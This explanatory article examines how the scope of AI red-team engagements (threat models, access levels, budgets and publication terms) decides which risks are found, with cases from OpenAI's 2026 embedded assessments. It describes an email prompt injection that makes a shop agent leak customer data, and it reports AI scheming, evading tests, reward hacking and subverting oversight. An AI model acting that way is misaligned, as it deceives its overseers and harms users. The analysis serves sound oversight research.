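# How the scope of a red-team engagement decides which AI risks are found

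## What the scope of a red-team engagement fixes

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before they do harm. In artificial intelligence, the attackers are people, sometimes aided by software, who try to make a model or product do something it should not, such as reveal private data, explain how to make a weapon or take an action that no user asked for. A red team may be internal (employed by the developer) or external. It works in engagements, which are periods of testing with a start, an end and agreed terms. Those terms are the engagement's scope. They determine what the testers attack, which harms they look for, how much of the system they see, how long they have and what they may tell anyone afterwards. Even a very good red team can miss a failure that falls outside the scope.

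The term "red team" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams", according to a 2025 article by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Cybersecurity adopted the term for people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. In its glossary entry for *red team*, NIST, the US standards agency, gives the aim as improving security by showing what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders.

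Red teaming has a looser meaning in AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* (2023) gives the industry definition as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, which would cover most kinds of safety testing. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and that it had no settled best practices. Some related activities are still worth distinguishing from red teaming.

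A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare two models. A red-teamer adapts each attempt to the result of the last, which makes results hard to compare but can reveal failures that nobody had written a test for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of government institutes, treats adversarial probing, automatically scored tests and expert assessment as separate methods. In expert assessment, specialists judge whether a system can do professional work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes a similar distinction. OpenAI had specialists try their own biology scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, to score how much it could help a novice. The company uses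 "red teaming" to mean stress-testing particular safeguards.

An audit is broader than a red-team engagement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit can include red teaming, but it can also establish that a company skipped a review it had promised, which prompting a model would not reveal. As CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. If testers find nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the terms under which they looked.

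### The parts of a scope

The scope first has to specify which version of a model will be tested. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares four versions that a developer might provide. A snapshot from before any safety work shows early abilities, but it is awkward to use and behaves differently from the product. A version with some protections lets testers probe the model's refusals. A version with all its filters may still lack the monitoring and account bans of a live service. Only the released product has all these protections, but by then the public can use it too. The developer usually chooses the version because only it has the unreleased ones.

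The scope also determines whether testers target the model alone or the whole system around it. CSET found that most exercises test the model in isolation, which suits testers with little time, although many of the harms people worry about arise when the model interacts with other software. For example, an app that passes data between a model and a search engine can fail at the connection between them even if the model looks fine when tested alone.

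The list of risks comes next, usually as a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. A later article from CSET, surveying 23 red-teaming resources, treats the threat model as the design choice that shapes all the others, because it determines which tests are "fair game" and what counts as harmful. The article compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope, but if it fears a persuasive caller, it gives them personnel files. Lockpicks may even spoil the second test, since a visitor carrying them looks suspicious to the staff.

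Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams at OpenAI generally set the first priorities, because they see the early results and know what the model is likely to be good at. Outside experts may then narrow or widen the list. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 leaned towards misinformation and bias in pictures. Some campaigns give testers set domains and threat models, while others give them open-ended instructions. This choice affects whether testers find unexpected risks. One unexpected finding came from red teaming GPT-4o's speech mode, where the model sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

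Access is the most carefully defined part of the scope, and the definitions are given below. The developer controls access. By default, OpenAI provides models and information that are intended for the public or ready for production, and it gives deeper access where an evaluation needs it.

Red-team engagements tend to be limited in both time and money. The developer's release date mostly determines how much calendar time is available. Money buys staff hours and computing. Outside evaluators are often short of both, and the International Network advises them to weigh the number of test items and repeated trials against what they can afford. The developer often pays. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it, and states that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that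 reports give the budget in turns, tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes), attempts, hours and cost. If scores were still rising when the budget ran out, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The scope also determines the testers' skills, because the developer picks either individual red-teamers or an outside organisation that picks its own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, conceded in a 2025 report on third-party assessment that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams might miss novel attacks. It added that few people combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's strongest ability or worst behaviour. Skills also limit which tools testers can use. CSET observes that testers who cannot write code must use a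 tool with a ready-made interface, and so adopt its makers' threat model.

The permitted methods, or rules of engagement, state how testers may attack and what they must leave alone, including whether they may use the internet, switch off the safety filters or attack the live service. They also need to specify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI notes that a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes with a simpler harness. In open-ended assessments, the outside team usually brings its own methods, within limits that the developer agrees to. In 2026, after incidents during outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI committed to reviewing how it agrees scope with testers and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

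Finally, the scope fixes the reporting terms, which set who receives the findings, in what detail, and who can withhold them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, says evaluators should state why they built a test, which risks it covers and in which contexts its results hold. But the developer commonly has a say over publication when the test used confidential material, and OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

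### Access levels

People often use "access" to mean several things that can vary separately. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include the use of checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), helpful-only models and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access exposes the rest, so evaluators can see and change the activations (the numbers that pass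 through the network as it works) and retrain the model towards a goal they choose.

Information has its own scale, from minimal to comprehensive, and covers the training data, how the developer has set up the deployed system, the developer's internal test results, and its safeguards. The reference point for time is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

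From these pieces they build three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read reasoning traces; switch safety filters on and off | Standing instructions to the model, dual-use topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
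| AL2 | Train it further on their own data, adjust how it picks words, see token probabilities and filter responses | Tool configurations and settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | See and change activations, train it towards their own objective, inspect the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

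Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways and that they had only public information about what companies provide. Their labels are also a little imprecise. They describe AL1 as "minimal information", yet it includes the architecture and performance figures of the safety filters, which they themselves grade as substantial. Even so, AL1 is demanding for a lowest level. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, so that engagement fell short of AL1 on time alone. At the other end of the scale, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

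(Brundage and colleagues use a similar-looking scale, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for something else: how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.)

Deeper access can partly make up for a short engagement. For example, token probabilities let evaluators reach a statistically firm result from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that the aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable in general. They give the example of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, some of which are very hard to detect from inputs and outputs even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

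### Five conditions for a reported finding

The parts of a scope act on a failure one after another. For a failure that exists in the system to end up in a report, five things have to go right:

1. It is on the list of risks, or the testers are free to look beyond the list.
2. Their access reaches the place where it occurs.
3. Their budget of time, money and skill is enough to trigger it.
4. Someone recognises what happened as a failure.
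5. The terms let them report it.

Failures are often not obvious, so someone has to recognise them. Ahmad and colleagues describe the work after a campaign as deciding which examples fall under an existing policy, whether they violate it and, where no policy applies, whether to write one. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, treats the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour as still open. Software now makes many of these judgements. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey used an AI model to score the target's answers, and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

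The chance that a given failure reaches the report is the product of five chances, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(reported) = P(in bounds) × P(reached) × P(triggered) × P(recognised) × P(reportable)

In an invented example, the shares of failures that get through the five steps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Each is more than half, but their product is 0.242, or about 24%. Of 100 such failures in a system, 80 would be within bounds, 56 of those within reach, about 34 triggered, 27 recognised and 24 reported. The other 76 would be false negatives for the report's readers, who could not tell at which step each one dropped out. The calculation does not assume that the steps are independent, because each figure applies only to the failures that got past the step before.

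Since every factor is at most 1, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. Suppose the developer in this example pays for enough testing to trigger every failure the testers can reach. The third figure rises from 0.6 to 1, but the total rises only from 24% to about 40%. If the testers' access does not let them reach the failure at all, the second figure is 0 and so is the product, however skilled the testers are and whether they have a week or a year. The product is also 0 if the topic is forbidden or nobody may release the report.

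Exact zeros are probably less common than very small numbers, because testers sometimes stray from their instructions. Testers may also ask for more access halfway through and get it, but that changes the scope of the engagement. The five figures are more a bookkeeping device than something anyone can measure directly, since nobody has a count of the failures that everyone missed. The product of the five figures covers only the steps up to the report, and the scope of the testing does not settle whether the developer then fixes the problem.

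### One agent under two scopes

Imagine an online shop with a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' chats and emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds.

Under one scope, the shop hires two specialists in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They have five days, two test accounts and the chat window on the live site. They are to report only abusive language, dangerous advice and disclosure of the agent's hidden instructions. Under the other scope, a mixed team has twenty business days and a private copy of the whole system, including a working inbox, made-up customers and a dummy payment account. One member used to investigate refund fraud. The team is to report data theft and wrongful refunds, whether caused by an attack or honest confusion, and anything else that looks wrong. They can read the agent's reasoning trace and every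 call it makes to the payment software.

Suppose the agent will obey instructions hidden in an incoming email and send a stranger another customer's address. The pair at the chat window cannot find this flaw because it is not on their list and they have no inbox. Either limit alone would stop them, and another month would change neither. The team with the copy has a fair chance of finding it, depending on how soon someone thinks to try such an email.

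Or suppose a confused customer describes two orders as one and the agent refunds both. A specialist at the chat window might well trigger this by accident. But without the shop's refund policy, and working from a list about abuse and dangerous advice, the specialist could easily mistake it for generous service and move on. The former fraud investigator would check the payment log.

A narrower scope can still find a risk that a wider one misses. Suppose the live site's abuse filter stops working when traffic is heavy. The pair with five days on the live site may run into this failure on a busy afternoon, but the team with the private copy will not, however long they test, because their copy has no other customers.

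## What published contracts and rules say about access, time and publication

A failure that testers find stays hidden if they aren't allowed to publish it, and the rules on publication are usually in private contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the third parties who assess its models before release. The company calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ, but they are specific enough to trace what happens to a finding.

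### OpenAI's contract excerpts

The excerpt on research publications lets the tester (the "Supplier") use whatever the tester creates or discovers (the "Supplier Work Product") for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before the tester publishes it or discloses it to anyone.

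How much this permits depends on the definition of confidential information, which includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product that came from using them. If a tester gets an unreleased model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the prompt that worked, the model's answer and the tester's conclusion that the safeguard is weak are all OpenAI's confidential information. The tester needs written permission to disclose any of them.

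A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. Developers do not normally release the early checkpoints and helpful-only versions that they give testers, so what a tester learns from those stays confidential even after the product is on sale. So does anything learned from a model that the developer never releases. Under this definition, testers with deeper access are more likely to find a failure but less likely to be allowed to publish it.

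The confidentiality excerpt is broader still. It covers the terms of the agreement, the work product (whichever model it came from), and anything the tester learns through the work about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. The tester may use this information only to do the job for OpenAI. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that came from someone else with the right to share it.

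The secrecy also covers the terms of the agreement. If the agreement gave a tester four days and no reasoning traces, the tester needs permission to say so, and a reader who doesn't know about those limits will put too much trust in a report of "no serious problems". Private warnings also count as disclosures. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or a court requires, but they make no exception for a tester who wants to alert a regulator or another developer whose model probably has the same flaw.

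The remaining excerpt is somewhat less strict. Secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may also publish non-commercial work based on a version that OpenAI has made generally available. This excerpt seems to come from a different kind of agreement, since it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Disclosing Party" while the others refer to a "Supplier", so a given tester cannot count on having all the exceptions. Two years is also a long time to wait, because a weak safeguard matters most to people using the model now, and the developer will probably have replaced that model several times before the period ends.

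OpenAI described much the same arrangement in its questionnaire answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Evaluators who ran their own tests on a deployed model could publish without asking. Results from pre-release red-teaming fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed prior approval, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

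| Where the finding came from | What the tester needs before publishing |
|---|---|
| A released product, tested independently | Nothing from OpenAI |
| A released model, tested as a supplier | OpenAI's written approval |
| An early checkpoint, a helpful-only version or an unreleased model | OpenAI's written approval to disclose confidential information, or a wait of two years where the agreement has that term and no trade secret is involved |

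None of this shows that OpenAI suppresses what testers find. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several groups have published detailed reports after such a review, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. However, the clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing publication or set a deadline for its answer. Outsiders can read the published reports, but they cannot tell how many drafts, if any, were refused or how much was cut during review.

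### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

The terms of outside testing became a public issue in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Ten days later, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work, and begins with two definitions on which the rest depends. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, stated together with the risks and conditions it covers.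 A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and must include any remaining risk.

The first area is the safety cases, from training through to public release. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions a safety case set, and whether the training methods reward deception, getting around restrictions, or reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task). The second area is the safeguards around a model. Assessors with grey-box access would test whether these withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of agents under realistic operating conditions and a role for outside auditors in investigating incidents, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI предложила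 правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Building a scope around claims lets everyone know in advance what would count against each claim, but a failure about which the developer has made no claim has no obvious place in that scope. OpenAI's document says that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed", which would require them to look beyond those claims. The company also expects to divide the work among several assessors by expertise. That is a sensible way to use their skills, but it leaves open who examines a failure that begins in training and appears only in how a monitor handles an agent.

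The principles give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and let them request redactions. The delay resembles a practice in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw commonly tells the maker first so that criminals cannot use it before it is fixed. This works very well for a working jailbreak but less well for a finding about training. If an assessor finds that a training method rewards deception, publishing the finding does not give outsiders a means of attack, and a long enough delay could keep it from the public until after the decision to release the model. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA* (Pires, 2026), OpenAI itself gives keeping the world informed and holding labs to account as reasons for having outside assessments.

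### The embedded assessments of November 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a period, with some of the access its staff have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement partly because outsiders have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have tried to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, the company's monitors may not cover every place where the model runs, and prompting the model would not reveal that gap. Apollo's third concern is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

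On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | A limit on what the public will learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records, some researchers | Remarks by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
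| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, past transcripts, safety case documents | No published results on internal-only models |
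| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Models whose internals its researchers can analyse on site | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's terms limit it to one reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by reward, but leave open which risks it examines. METR sets its own priorities and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may still make the models safer, but it is less useful to a reader who wants an independent verdict.

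Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

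Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any result about an internal-only model, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is similar to the old contract's rule on unreleased models, and it covers a stage that Apollo considers among the most dangerous in a model's life. The committee will receive the complete report, so a serious finding about an internal model would reach people with some power over the company, but the public could not learn of it directly from the published version.

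### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot is the largest of the four for which OpenAI or the assessors have given figures. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They are looking for "subversion", which means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, sets Apollo four claims to assess:

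1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Rigorous tests and red-team attacks do not elicit it.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out nearly the same list of claims, which it said any developer must be able to make with confidence. The wording differs in two places. Apollo's second claim was that strong testing suggests the model has no propensity for subversion, whereas OpenAI's is only that testing does not elicit it. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would satisfy OpenAI's wording and might still have the propensity. In the fourth claim, Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning would be "detected", and OpenAI wrote "detectable". Legible reasoning in a log that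 nobody reads is detectable but goes undetected. The changes may just be loose drafting, but when a scope is made of claims, their wording determines how demanding it is.

Apollo Research plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It may also publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. This is an improvement on the 2025 excerpts, under which a tester needed permission even to disclose the terms, because readers who know what Apollo could not examine will not mistake the gap for a clean result.

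A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule is partly reasonable, because a casual remark can be mistaken and shouldn't be published as fact. But it also gives the developer a say in whether the assessor can publish failures that don't appear in any record the assessor can see.

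NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricts which employees may talk to Apollo's team. It pre-approves certain employees, and if anyone else approaches the team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about what assessors learn informally. OpenAI would still know if an employee told the team something awkward about the company, so some employees will probably decide not to.

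### How the terms compare with Altman's pledge

The assessors say the pilots do not provide what Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo said before the work began that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

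The messages matter because employees can learn about problems by chance, as when someone complains in a channel that a test keeps failing and a colleague working on something else notices. Assessors who receive a set of documents chosen to fit a claim will see only what the developer thought relevant. Von Arx said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Even a generous list of documents can't replace this, because whoever draws it up misses the same things the company does.

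The assessors may publish, a freedom that an employee lacks. Altman's promise covered access but not reporting, and an evaluator with a full employee's access and an ordinary employee's confidentiality agreement would be of little use to the public. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with acting voluntarily but concludes that the programme falls short of the promise. He also observes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Ahmad defended the pilots as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

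The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to an attempt to influence the decision during talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both, as well as a memo in which Nightingale argued that the access offered was less than the announcement had promised and too little to assess Apollo's claims.

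The two accounts do not quite contradict each other. OpenAI's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first, and Apollo's first report is to be about training. Chen's word "initial" would fit a plan that starts small and grows. But the list for the first stage already included multiple models, both released and unreleased, as well as monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors had flagged. The talks were still under way on 5 December, and the two sides' public statements are not enough to show which account is right.

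If Meinke's description is accurate and nothing changes, Apollo could test the first claim for part of one model's training. It could not assess the other three, because it cannot see the evidence about red teaming, internal use and monitoring. Six people working for four months, roughly 500 working days in total before subtracting holidays, would not make up for the missing evidence.

### METR's redacted evidence at Anthropic

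Developers can also restrict what an assessor publishes after giving it unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate too.

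The redactions left METR's conclusion public. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. But outsiders have to take the estimate largely on METR's word, because they cannot check whether the same data would support a factor of 1.5 or 3, or whether METR overlooked another explanation. Redacting the evidence for a finding like this is much better than banning publication, because readers still get the warning, but it works only as long as they trust the assessor.

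Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence is harder to dismiss than commercial secrecy would be. If the evidence shows how AI speeds up AI research, publishing it might hasten the speedup that worries METR's readers. But a company worried only about its competitors would redact the same pages, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive it had.

### Rules from outside the companies

The developers wrote or negotiated all of these terms. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with EU law, provides an outside standard for comparison. It sets a figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which the November pilots easily meet. Transluce's six weeks contain at most 30 working days, and Apollo's four months contain more than 80. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI is not about the number of days, which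 may be because that is easy to check. The Code is much less exact about access, which it says should be "appropriate", a word open to interpretation. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed are one attempt to define it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 covers the minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions in the final report. A shared format would let readers compare two assessments and see that one team had access to reasoning traces and the other did not, but developers could still refuse that access.

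In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels for audits, from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They suggest AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The November pilots could not support an AAL-4 conclusion because OpenAI selects the models and records, decides on requests for more, and approves the assessors' staff. A company may have good reasons for keeping these powers, but a dishonest one could use them to steer the assessors away from the evidence.

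### The dispute over confidentiality

Developers have three main reasons for keeping control. The first is protecting trade secrets. An assessor who sees training data and source code learns things a competitor would pay for, and the contract excerpts protect such secrets for longer than anything else. The second is preventing misuse, because a published jailbreak gives others instructions to follow. The third is security during the test. Cyber evaluators may need internet access and lowered safeguards, and this can go wrong, as it did in the 2026 incidents that led OpenAI to review such requests.

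Critics can accept all three reasons and still object to the terms. Protecting a trade secret justifies removing a passage from a public report, but not withholding it from everyone. Under Transluce's arrangement, for example, a board committee gets the full text, although that committee oversees OpenAI and belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it is not an outside body. The danger of misuse lies mostly in the details, so an assessor can report that one prompt defeated the safeguards in nine cases out of ten and publish the prompt only after the flaw is repaired. Deep access should also pose less of a security risk with the November assessors, because they work on site and on the company's terms. The three reasons do little to explain why an assessor who has already signed a confidentiality agreement should have to notify OpenAI before talking to an engineer.

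According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered third-party assessment instead. This makes the access OpenAI gives assessors more important, because third-party assessment is a weaker alternative when access is more limited.

More access alone would not be enough. In September, when the pledges were new, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how anyone could ensure that the results would be useful. An assessor with full access might still lack the staff to read a million transcripts, or a method for telling a scheming model from a confused one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions.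 It proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the result publicly. This would require the developer to make a falsifiable claim and hand over the records that could disprove it.

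## What red teams are asked to look for: reviews of threat-model lists

Even testers with full access and the right to publish will mostly find the kinds of failure they were asked to look for. The developer, or a company building a product on the developer's model, usually lists the risks before testing starts, drawing on company policy, published catalogues of risks and attacks, earlier incidents, and the law.

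### From a list of risks to test cases

Microsoft's AI red team takes its safety categories from company policy and works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define harms such as hate speech and the encouragement of self-harm, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). For security, it relies on two catalogues from the American nonprofit MITRE: ATT&CK, which covers the methods of ordinary hackers, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI models. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a shorter list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Catalogues like these help testers think of ways to attack a system, but they don't show which failures would do the most damage in a company's own product.

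For that reason, the Microsoft team starts from the damage and works backwards. For example, it might start with the risk that an email-summarising assistant could lead a user to a malicious link, then trace that risk back to hidden instructions in a scammer's email. The team describes each case by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who means no harm. The team also skips attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, won't obey instructions written in it. This saves time, but if the team underestimates a model, it will skip the test that would have corrected the mistake.

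*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, which interviewed experts, talked to firms and took part in exercises. It suggests choosing red-team targets from in-house risk assessments, users' complaints about earlier versions, and harms named in regulation. The UK's Online Safety Act, for instance, gives special priority to protecting children from pornography and from content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The law can also limit what red teams test. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so testers can't directly check whether a model will produce it.

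Ofcom gives a fictional example in which a social media service, used mostly by children, plans to add a chatbot that produces text and images. Its staff are worried about eating disorder content and bring in a specialist. The team agrees on a definition, reads the research, looks at what users have already encountered on the service, and decides to cover anorexia, bulimia and binge eating. It invents personas, including a child who comes across such content while asking about exercise or celebrities, and a child with an eating disorder who uses code words to search for it. Team members write prompts to suit these personas, and a language model generates 10,000 variations of the prompts. Software classifiers check the replies to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produce the specified harm. The chatbot does worst on role-play prompts, and worse with images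 than with text.

Each step narrows the search a little. The definition excludes borderline content, a handful of personas represent all children, and the machine-generated variations add thousands of tests but perhaps few new ideas. The classifiers detect only eating-disorder content, so they would label a reply that mocked a child's accent as safe.

Many researchers inherit their list of harms from the prompts they reuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use red-team datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Ten of them reused existing datasets and generally kept the categories of harm as well. One used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories, and found that many of its entries merely reworded the same harmful action. Another sampled mostly illegal suggestions,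 judging fake news about celebrities to be less severe. A third, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Each choice is defensible, but someone who downloads the dataset later may see only the categories and assume they cover the full range of harms.

These interviews are better evidence about universities than about companies. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, partly because few of the invited industry practitioners agreed to take part.

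### What the reviews found

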